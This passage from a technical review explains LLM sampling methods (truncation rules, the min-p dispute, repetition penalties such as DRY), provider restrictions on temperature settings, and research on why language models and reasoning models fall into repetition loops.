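
Now take a token that never follows this context. All the true probability belongs to the other tokens, so the model must give those at least e^(−δ) in total. The impossible token can get no more than the remainder:

pᵢ ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

Every token above that threshold therefore has a true probability greater than zero. For instance, if the model always gives every token at least 90% of its true probability, no impossible token can get more than 10%.

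The guarantee is weaker in practice because nobody knows δ for a real model. A rule that allows tokens with a probability of 1% is safe only if the model gives every token at least 99% of its true probability, which is a demanding condition. A 10% threshold would be easier to justify, but it would remove "coin" from the flat example for no good reason. The theorem gives a reason to remove improbable tokens, but it doesn't show that any common setting is right.

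Some of the errors come from the network's final step. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers called the hidden state, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix with one row per token to get the logits. The hidden state typically has a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary can have a hundred thousand tokens or more. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, so the model can't produce some probability distributions however long it trains. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

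A tiny model shows the problem. Let the hidden state be a single number h, and let the logits of three tokens be h, 0 and −h. Suppose that in real text the first and third tokens each come next half the time and the second never does. The model would need high logits for both the first and the third, but raising one lowers the other. Even perfect training can do no better than h = 0, which gives every token a probability of one third, including the one that never occurs. Because the three probabilities are equal, any threshold that removes the second token also removes the other two.

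Finlayson and colleagues proposed using W to find such tokens. If training has reached the lowest possible loss, the true distribution p* must satisfy Wᵀp* = Wᵀp, which in this example means that the first and third tokens are equally likely. Assuming that δ is 0.5 also limits every true probability to at most ⅓ × e^0.5, or 0.55. The second token could have a true probability of zero under both conditions, with 0.5 for each of the others, so the method drops it. If the first token had a probability of zero, the third would too, and the second would have a probability of 1, which is above the limit, so the method keeps the first and third tokens. In pilot experiments on open-ended writing, this method beat threshold rules on automatic and human measures, but only at conservative settings close to greedy decoding.

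### The dispute over min-p

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the min-p paper for a talk in 2025. The main evidence on writing quality was a study with human readers. Llama 3 70B wrote stories at three temperatures, and 54 people who had passed attention checks rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. These are the mean scores at the looser of two settings:

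| Temperature | Plain sampling: quality / diversity | Top-p 0.9: quality / diversity | Min-p 0.05: quality / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Min-p has the highest score in every row, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it was better on both counts.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the published data and found much weaker evidence for min-p. Early versions of the min-p paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of all those collected. The claim of a significant advantage came from one test that pooled every condition. These included a stricter setting with top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and got diversity scores of about 2. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the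 looser setting separately for each temperature, measure and rival, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. After correcting for the 12 comparisons, it was significantly better in only one, quality against plain sampling at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more readers preferred plain sampling than min-p.

The scores also give a rough idea of how noisy they are. Plain sampling has no strict or loose setting, but readers rated it twice, once alongside the strict settings and once alongside the loose ones. At a temperature of 1, its quality score was 7.55 in one group and 7.96 in the other. This 0.41-point gap is larger than the 0.35 points between min-p and top-p in the table. With three stories per condition, chance could easily account for differences of this size.

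The first study was also a poor test of min-p's main claimed advantage. Its software applied temperature after truncation, so top-p was never applied to a flattened distribution. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study that applied temperature first, replaced the three short samples with one complete story, gave readers more time and compared min-p with top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. They report that it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded from the same data that min-p beat the other rules only at temperatures of 2 and 3, in conditions where it scored lower than it did at a lower temperature. They also found that one min-p score, printed as 7.80, should have been 5.80.

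The benchmark results follow a similar pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored as follows in Nguyen and colleagues' tests:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 6.2% |

Min-p greatly slows the decline, but top-p at the lowest temperature has the best score in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger sweep on the same benchmark, covering nine models in base and instruction-trained versions, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When every rule got the same number of tries at finding good settings, min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

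Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users tend to pick a temperature and keep it. Min-p is clearly the better choice for someone committed to a temperature of 1.5, but the evidence gives little reason to prefer it if the user is free to lower the temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all the common rules perform about equally well once tuned, but say more research would be needed to confirm this.

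### Looking beyond the next token

All these rules consider only the next-token distribution. In 2026, Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, proposed a rule called EPIC that also estimates how uncertain the text after that token would be. Their motivation is that small errors in a model's probabilities can build up over a long text, until its entropy is far from that of human writing. For each candidate token y, EPIC estimates H(y), the entropy of the next k tokens if the text continued from y, and changes the probabilities to

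new p(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−α H(y))

Suppose "ring" (0.26) leads to continuations with an entropy of 20 and "letter" (0.20) to continuations with an entropy of 15. With α = 0.1, their weights become 0.035 and 0.045, so "letter" overtakes "ring". The method uses the α that gives the lowest loss on held-out text. Since α = 0 would leave the model unchanged, this choice can't raise the loss on that text.

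Estimating H(y) for a whole vocabulary would require running the model many thousands of times per token. EPIC avoids most of these runs by using the known fact that sampling is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the largest result. After adding the noise, EPIC uses upper and lower limits on the entropy to rule out nearly all tokens, so only a handful need a proper estimate.

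Ahmed and Singh report that EPIC beat top-k, top-p and min-p on creative writing and summaries, as judged by a language model, and also did better on mathematics. They say it limits both repetitive and incoherent continuations, but with a single fixed α, the formula can push towards either lower or higher entropy, not both.

### Penalties for repetition

Truncation does not stop a model from repeating itself and can make a loop inescapable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that top-p with a threshold of 0.9 leaves only one candidate whenever a token's probability is 0.9 or more. If that holds for every token in a repeated phrase, the chance of leaving the loop is zero. Without truncation, the model always has some chance of escape, though it may be too small to matter.

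Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text has already used. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, however often the token has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each appearance. The multiplicative penalty, introduced by Nitish Keskar and colleagues in 2019, divides a positive logit by a number slightly above 1 and multiplies a negative logit by it. If d is the total reduction and only this one token is affected, its probability p becomes

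p e^(−d) / (p e^(−d) + 1 − p)

The multiplicative penalty is flawed because adding 10 to every logit changes its effect, even though the addition alone leaves the probabilities unchanged. Dividing by 1.2 lowers a logit of 4 by 0.67 and a logit of 14 by 2.33. The same setting can therefore be mild for one model and harsh for another.

A more selective method is DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", which the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed in 2024. It penalises a token only if choosing it would extend a word-for-word repeat. Say a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and now ends in "the cat sat on". The last four tokens match an earlier passage that continued with "the", so DRY lowers the logit of "the" and leaves other tokens alone. For a match of n tokens, the reduction is

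λ × b^(n − a), if n is at least a

With the usual settings (λ = 0.8, b = 1.75, a = 2), the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.45 for four and 13.1 for seven. The table shows how each penalty affects the leading token in the two examples if that token has appeared before and the others haven't.

| Penalty | Reduction in logit | "ring", from 0.26 to | "time", from 0.92 to |
|---|---|---|---|
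| Presence, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Frequency, 0.5, after four uses | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Multiplicative, 1.2, logit of 4 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Multiplicative, 1.2, logit of 14 | 2.33 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| DRY, match of four tokens | 2.45 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

A fixed penalty lowers a token's probability much more when the choice is open than when the token is near-certain. Stopping a loop requires the opposite, because the next token in a loop is usually near-certain. A token with a probability of 0.99 still has 0.97 after a presence penalty of 1, so top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes every other token. DRY's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as the repeat gets longer.

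In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY on 16,566 texts from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They counted how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. This happened at 12.4% of steps with no penalty, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 8.3% with the multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. A control that disturbed the logits equally often, but without looking for repeats, made almost no difference (12.1%). Banning repeated sequences outright lowered the rate to 4.3%, but it reduced Llama-3-70B's scores by more than ten points on two knowledge and mathematics tests. DRY caused no measurable loss on those tests.

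They also showed human raters 600 pairs of texts. Raters preferred DRY to no penalty for avoiding loops in 48% of cases, and the reverse in 7%. Raters preferred DRY's formatting to the multiplicative penalty's in 64% of cases, and the reverse in 8%. DRY preserves formatting by treating line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as "sequence breakers". A match can't extend across them, and DRY never penalises them.

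Chen and Wang showed in October 2026 that the breakers also prevent DRY from heavily penalising some repetition. If a repeated line has a breaker every few tokens, as in computer-readable data or lists of short entries, no match gets long enough for a large penalty. They inserted a colon into repeated text at regular intervals and measured how many of the passages locked under top-p stayed locked under DRY. The share was 61% with six tokens between colons and 0.2% with eight. In ordinary generation with six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

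They also found that DRY lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because a derivation has to repeat the same expressions constantly. In the DRY paper, Weidmann and colleagues saw no loss on one of these benchmarks, but they used a larger model, so the harm may depend on the model. When users asked for word-for-word repetition, DRY reduced the share of requests that the models completed from over 90% to about 10%.

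Chen and Wang's remedy is a penalty based on how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens, regardless of breakers. Adding it to DRY cut the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0 in 1,800 texts. Replacing DRY's own penalty with it left one such loop and restored the mathematics scores, but most models then included fewer of the requested items in their lists than they did with DRY.

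### How the providers took over the settings

These experiments used open models, whose users control every step of decoding. With a commercial model, a developer sends a request to the company's servers and can change only the settings that the company accepts. In an early restriction, OpenAI fixed temperature and top-p at 1 and the presence and frequency penalties at 0 for o1-preview, the reasoning model it released in September 2024.

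Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models. According to the guide, the models' reasoning is optimised for that value, and lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics. This advice reverses the earlier practice of lowering the temperature for tasks with one right answer.

Chen and Wang's results on other models make the warning about loops plausible. If software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p at 0.9, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82, instead of 0.9, to become the sole candidate. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced loops that ran to the length limit from 53 to 24 in 360 texts by Qwen3-4B, and from 40 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama completed far fewer tasks at a temperature of 1 without truncation than at its recommended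 settings. A temperature of 1 suits a model whose developer has prepared it for that setting, but it isn't a safe default for every model.

Google has gone from advising developers on sampling settings to overriding them in some newer models. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that, according to Google's migration guide, the temperature, top-k and top-p that a developer sends have no effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.6 Flash, and future generations will reject any request that contains them. Schmalbach warns that the current behaviour is easy to miss, because a program that sends a temperature of 0.2 still gets an answer, with no sign that the setting was ignored.

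Anthropic restricted sampling settings in stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in autumn 2025, developers could set temperature or top-p, but requests that set both failed. With Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default produced an error. Axios reported the release in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer complained of "more gotchas than the announcement implied", including this error.

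The change also affected Cursor, a coding tool that uses Claude. In a support thread titled *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's makers acknowledged a bug in which their software still sent a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud service, although the model no longer accepted one. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, tells its users that Opus 4.7 will ignore the three settings. The same request may therefore fail when sent directly but succeed through an intermediary, with the requested setting ignored.

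Anthropic has kept the restriction in its later models, carrying it over unchanged from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Fable 5. For the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. The previous version, Fable 5.1, rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to documentation from LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to different models.

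Both companies let developers adjust how much a model reasons before it answers, but this does not replace control over randomness. According to Schmalbach, Google suggests using written instructions to make answers more consistent, without promising the same effect as the old settings. On models that ignore or reject the temperature setting, developers can no longer set it to 0 to get nearly repeatable answers. Researchers have also lost one way to separate the model's contribution from that of the decoding rule. For example, Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random digit at three temperatures, a test that cannot be run on Claude Fable 5.1.

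## Why models repeat themselves, 2019 to 2026

Penalties and truncation act only after a model has made repetition probable. From 2019, several research groups looked for the reason in training. Some blamed the loss function, and others blamed the difference between the human text a model learns from and its own output, which it has to continue. Others pointed to a feedback effect, in which each repeat makes the next one more probable, or to the repetition in ordinary human writing. Most groups tested their explanation by building a remedy, but nearly all the remedies worked, so it was hard to tell which explanation was right.

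### The training objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetition to the cross-entropy loss. This loss rewards a high probability for the correct token but puts little emphasis on which token ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only the first. It also scores one token at a time, so it doesn't penalise a passage for repeating itself.

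"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" (2019) tested a network trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia by having it continue 50-word openings by 100 words. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The network also favoured repetition when the whole context was human writing. Its top prediction appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the real next word did so 49% of the time.

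Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss:

L = −ln p(correct token) − α Σ ln(1 − p(c)), summed over c in C

Here C contains every word already in the context except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a word in C with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01, so the penalty falls mainly on repeats to which the model gives a high probability.

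In a sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation with greedy decoding, and training then lowers the probability of each word in a repeated sequence. This took only 1,500 training steps on top of an existing model.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Same, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
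| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Paid raters preferred beam search text from the model with both penalties over beam search text from the original model in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it over top-p samples from the original model in 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A small group of language researchers preferred it over the top-p samples in 83%.

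Adding a penalty on repeats cut repetition under greedy decoding to about an eighth of its previous level but barely changed perplexity. Models can therefore score about the same on the ordinary loss and still write very differently. The result is weaker evidence that the ordinary loss causes loops, because the penalty would reduce repeats whatever their cause.

### From human text to the model's own output

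Language models are trained on real text, but in use they continue text they have generated themselves, so one odd word might lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Welleck and colleagues counted it among the flaws of standard training.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested whether errors pile up as a model generates text. It gave models 100-token contexts of several kinds, including human text, model output, and shuffled or random words. The models recovered from the damaged contexts and wrote text of reasonable quality, and even after random words the output kept the basic structure of language. If errors piled up, the text should have been badly damaged.

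The result is evidence against exposure bias as a general explanation for bad output, but weaker evidence against it as an explanation for loops. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, pointed out that the test used plain sampling. A sampled sentence soon departs from the one before it, which breaks the pattern a loop depends on.

Stronger evidence comes from models' predictions when the context contains no errors. In *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, Guan and Huang (2023) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 passages and tracked its predictions. Early in training, it predicted a word already in the context at about 90% of positions, even when the context was human text, and it learned to predict new words only later.

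The held-out loss began to rise at step 1,500, when the model still predicted far too many repeats. Stopping training then, the standard way to avoid overfitting, would therefore have kept a repetitive model. Further training brought repetition close to the human level, but the text no longer fitted its prompt well. Researchers later tried deliberate overfitting, called hyperfitting, to reduce repetition. A model trained on 1,000 passages is an extreme case, but it shows that a model can develop a strong preference for repeats without any exposure to its own mistakes.

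### Each repeat makes the next more probable

Xu and colleagues fed a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each word at each repetition. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, the model would give "oranges" a higher probability than after "I love" alone.

The experiment used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, even the random strings, one earlier occurrence of a sentence or string raised the probability of more than 90% of the words when it was repeated. The average probability kept rising with further repeats and then levelled off. It rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so it is especially likely to start a loop.

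Chen and Wang found that within a few repetitions, this feedback can lock a loop under top-p sampling, leaving no other token to choose. If a penalty lowers the loop token's logit by d, the loop stays locked as long as

ln( q / (1 − q) ) − d ≥ ln( π / (1 − π) )

where q is the token's probability before the penalty and π is the top-p threshold. With π = 0.9, a penalty of 1 raises the probability needed from 0.9 to only 0.96, which a self-reinforcing loop can still reach.

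Xu and colleagues designed a training method called DITTO to reverse the feedback. It fills training texts with one endlessly repeated sentence and teaches the model to make each repeat less probable than the last. The loss for a word in the nth repeat is

L = −ln( 1 − | pₙ − λ pₙ₋₁ | )

where pₙ is the word's current probability and pₙ₋₁ is its probability one repeat earlier, which training treats as fixed. With λ = 0.5, the probability should halve each time. If a word had a probability of 0.4 in the previous repeat, the loss is zero at 0.2 and rises to 0.51 at 0.6.

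They compared DITTO with unlikelihood training on the same Wikipedia task, using greedy decoding. Higher MAUVE scores again mean text closer to human writing.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 14.5% | 34 | 25.68 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 57 | 26.98 |
| Both unlikelihood penalties | 7.6% | 0.05% | 48 | 25.95 |
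| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 77 | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

The model with both unlikelihood penalties repeated itself least, but Xu and colleagues found that its text usually had little to do with the prompt. Human raters preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons. Unlikelihood training made loops rarer without removing the feedback. When the researchers fed repeated sentences to the unlikelihood models, their probabilities still rose with every repeat, while in the DITTO model they fell rapidly.

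With top-p sampling, the training method mattered much less for repetition. The original model repeated 1.4% of its four-word sequences and the DITTO model 0.98%, both close to the 1.1% in human text. Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but the loop can start only if the decoding rule allows it. Self-reinforcement also doesn't explain why a model trained on Wikipedia would learn to copy whole sentences, since only 0.02% of the sentences there repeat the one before.

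### Repetition in the training text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argued that models repeat themselves because their training text contains ordinary, harmless repetition. An article about an army, for example, has to mention the army many times. The researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how often word pairs repeated, divided each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training data.

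Repetition dropout is a training method that tests whether models repeat themselves because they learn to rely on repeated phrases in their training text. It randomly hides those phrases from attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. On Wikipedia text, hiding 60% of the repeated phrases during training cut the share of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 32.6% to 2.1%. Hiding the same number of random words cut it only to 22.7%.

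Despite this improvement, perplexity worsened from 22.0 to 28.3. Earlier occurrences of a word help a model predict later ones, especially when the word is tied to the text's subject. When the researchers hid the earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary model, it gave the next occurrence a clearly lower probability. A model that ignored all repetition would be worse at following a topic.

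Li and colleagues then argued that earlier remedies had worked because they also penalised repeats in training. They tested this by narrowing the penalty in ScaleGrad, a method similar to unlikelihood training that penalises every word already in the context. The full method left 4.4% of four-word sequences repeated. Penalising only words in repeated phrases, 19% of all words, left 6.9%, and penalising a random selection of the same size left 10.9%. Penalising repeats had the most effect per word penalised, but even the random penalty removed two thirds of the repetition, so this test supports their claim less firmly than the dropout experiment does.

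Guan and Huang supplied a more striking test. They trained the same small model on three versions of Wikipedia and counted how many of its greedy texts ended in a loop:

- With ordinary passages, 60.4% did.
- With passages made of 30 unrelated sentences, 96.0% did. Such passages repeat common words even more than real articles do.
- With unrelated sentences chosen so that any five neighbours shared at most one token, usually the full stop, only 1.7% did.

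Guan and Huang attribute these results partly to a failure to learn connections between distant sentences, which the random passages lacked. But the passages without shared words also lacked those connections, and the model trained on them hardly ever looped. Repetition in the data explains that difference better.

Neither the training data nor the loss fully explains repetition. Repetition dropout nearly eliminated it with the ordinary loss, and unlikelihood training did the same with the ordinary data. The most plausible explanation is that the loss rewards a model for learning the copying in human text, so changing either the data or the loss reduces repetition. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a report on models that read scanned documents, likewise concludes that such repetition has no single root cause and isn't only a failure of decoding.

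The data explanation also partly explains why early chatbots seemed to have stopped repeating themselves. Larger models helped only up to a point. In Meta's OPT series, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Fine-tuning data made a large difference. Llama 2 7B repeated 47.8% of its word pairs under greedy decoding. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive as Alpaca, increased it to 54.1%.

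### Loops return in reasoning models

Repetition became a problem again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. These chains contain many restatements, checks and fresh starts. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of models that work with images and video, describes one such model that was given a video of someone arranging shapes and repeatedly wrote that the person "then places another triangle next to the circle".

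In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models loop. They gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, and drew 20 answers of up to 30,000 tokens per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a loop if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. They chose a strict threshold because mathematics reuses expressions. When they tried strings of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless repetition.

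| Model | Answers that looped with greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Within each family, smaller models looped more. The OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, which means their developers trained them on chains of reasoning that the larger model had written. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop in 4% of answers, but the smaller student looped in 30%. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the training data's distribution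 and the one the student learns.

Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The 1.5B student looped on 51% of attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% at the 20 easiest. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on problems they could solve.

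### A hard step and an easy repeat

Pipis and colleagues explain many of these loops with a small theorem. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p, and with probability p it does something easy, such as restating a known fact. The student has learned the easy action but can't tell the n situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If q₀ is its probability for the easy action and qᵢ its probability for hard step i, its average loss is

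−p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ ln qᵢ

Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probabilities match the average frequencies, so the best it can do is

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With n = 5 and p = 0.3, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time. The student can't distinguish that step from four others, so it divides the 70% among all five and gives each a probability of 0.14, while restatement, the easy action, keeps its 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the correct step, but the student always picks the restatement, and picks it again if the situation afterwards looks the same. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, since each would get only 0.23.

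Temperature changes how often the student repeats itself, but not what it has learned. At a temperature of 0.2, this student would still choose the easy action about 90% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the easy action 30% of the time, just like the teacher. But it gets out of the loop mostly by making mistakes, since it takes a wrong step 56% of the time and the correct one only 14% of the time.

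The researchers trained an 85-million-parameter model on an artificial maze to see whether a real network would do this. In the maze, a path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. At each step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction was hard to learn. With greedy decoding, the model mostly bounced between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. When shorter branches made the choice easier to learn, the model hardly looped.

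In a variant whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 raised success to about 72%, but the model's walks still averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker3's loops on the AIME problems largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but its answers remained longer than its teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

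The researchers also looked for the mechanism in a real answer. On a problem that pairs up 12 letters into two-letter words, the 1.5B student got stuck writing that "the word is the two letters in order". They cut the answer just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for a useful insight. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. Because the teacher could take the hard step from the same text, the student's weakness explains this loop better than the damaged context does.

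### Small errors that persist

A model can also loop when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the maze, each training walk took a branch at random, followed it to the end, and started again if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the junction. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05, but the errors were correlated, so the branch with a slightly higher probability on one visit usually had the highest probability on the next. Because greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, the model took the same wrong turn repeatedly. The most visited branch in each maze got 11.8 visits on average, and the model reached the goal in 44% of mazes.

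The model might have been copying its own earlier choice, so the researchers also tracked its second choice, which greedy decoding never selects. The first choice stayed the same between visits 80% of the time, and the second 60%. Copying alone can't explain why the second choice persisted, because it never appeared in the text.

Sampling at a positive temperature usually breaks this kind of loop, because the model's probabilities are nearly right. At the positive temperatures tested, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 its walks were as long as a perfect learner's. Changing the training data prevented loops even with greedy decoding. When each branch in the training walks became 0.1 less probable after a visit, the model never entered the same branch twice and solved every maze.

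The real example closest to the maze is a problem about numbers divisible by 22. The 1.5B student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several more times. Continuing from the contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 samples and the student in 19. That gap is much larger than the slight errors in the maze, so the match isn't exact. Hard steps and persistent errors probably both contributed to the repetition.

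Self-reinforcement adds to both mechanisms. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping walks to the data for the maze with the hard junction, so that they made up one in a thousand walks. The new model behaved normally at first, but after several returns to the start, the probability of another rose towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34. This connects Xu and colleagues' feedback effect to Li and colleagues' data explanation, since even a few repetitive texts can teach a model that repetition tends to continue.

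The maze is much simpler than real reasoning, as Pipis and colleagues acknowledge. They also retrained the maze models after a reader found a bug in how their software handled padding. Retraining changed some results, including the ones given here, but not the main conclusions. The bug didn't affect the tests on real models.

### Circular reasoning and an early warning

In *Circular Reasoning* (January 2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues questioned whether a model's size or training by a teacher model had much to do with looping. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to cause loops. Three of its seven task types demand long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places. The other four are puzzles that require careful tracking, such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. They counted numerical loops (repeated digits) separately from statement loops (repeated sentences).

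| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, base model | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

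Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size across all their models, but within each family, statement loops became rarer as models grew, as Pipis and colleagues' account predicts. Numerical loops showed no such pattern, and in Qwen3 they increased with size. The evidence on teachers is mixed. An 8B model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 line had fewer statement loops (6.3%) than Qwen3 8B. Looping may depend on how well the student learned rather than on whether it had a teacher.

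The two kinds of loop seem to need different explanations. Numerical loops appear in base models as often as in reasoning models and persist at a temperature of 1. A long calculation can correctly produce a row of zeros or a recurring decimal, which soon fills the recent context with a repeating pattern. Self-reinforcement can then explain the loop, even if no step in the calculation is hard. Statement loops are rare in base models and tend to begin when a reasoning model can't solve a problem but keeps trying. This fits the explanation that models repeat earlier text when doing so is easier than producing the next step.

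Duan and colleagues also found that, for some time before a statement loop, the model returns to the same few ideas in different words, starting many sentences with words such as "But" and "Wait". Once literal repetition begins, attention helps to maintain it, because the model attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the latest tokens, which are now all repeats.

They used the circling phase as a warning signal. A simple classifier reads the network's internal numbers for each sentence and gives a score xᵢ, which is higher when the state resembles a loop. A running total then separates a lasting change from a brief spike:

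Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in normal answers. If r is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the total goes from 0 to 0.7, 1.3 and 2.1. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a set level for several sentences in a row. A single high score followed by low ones drains away.

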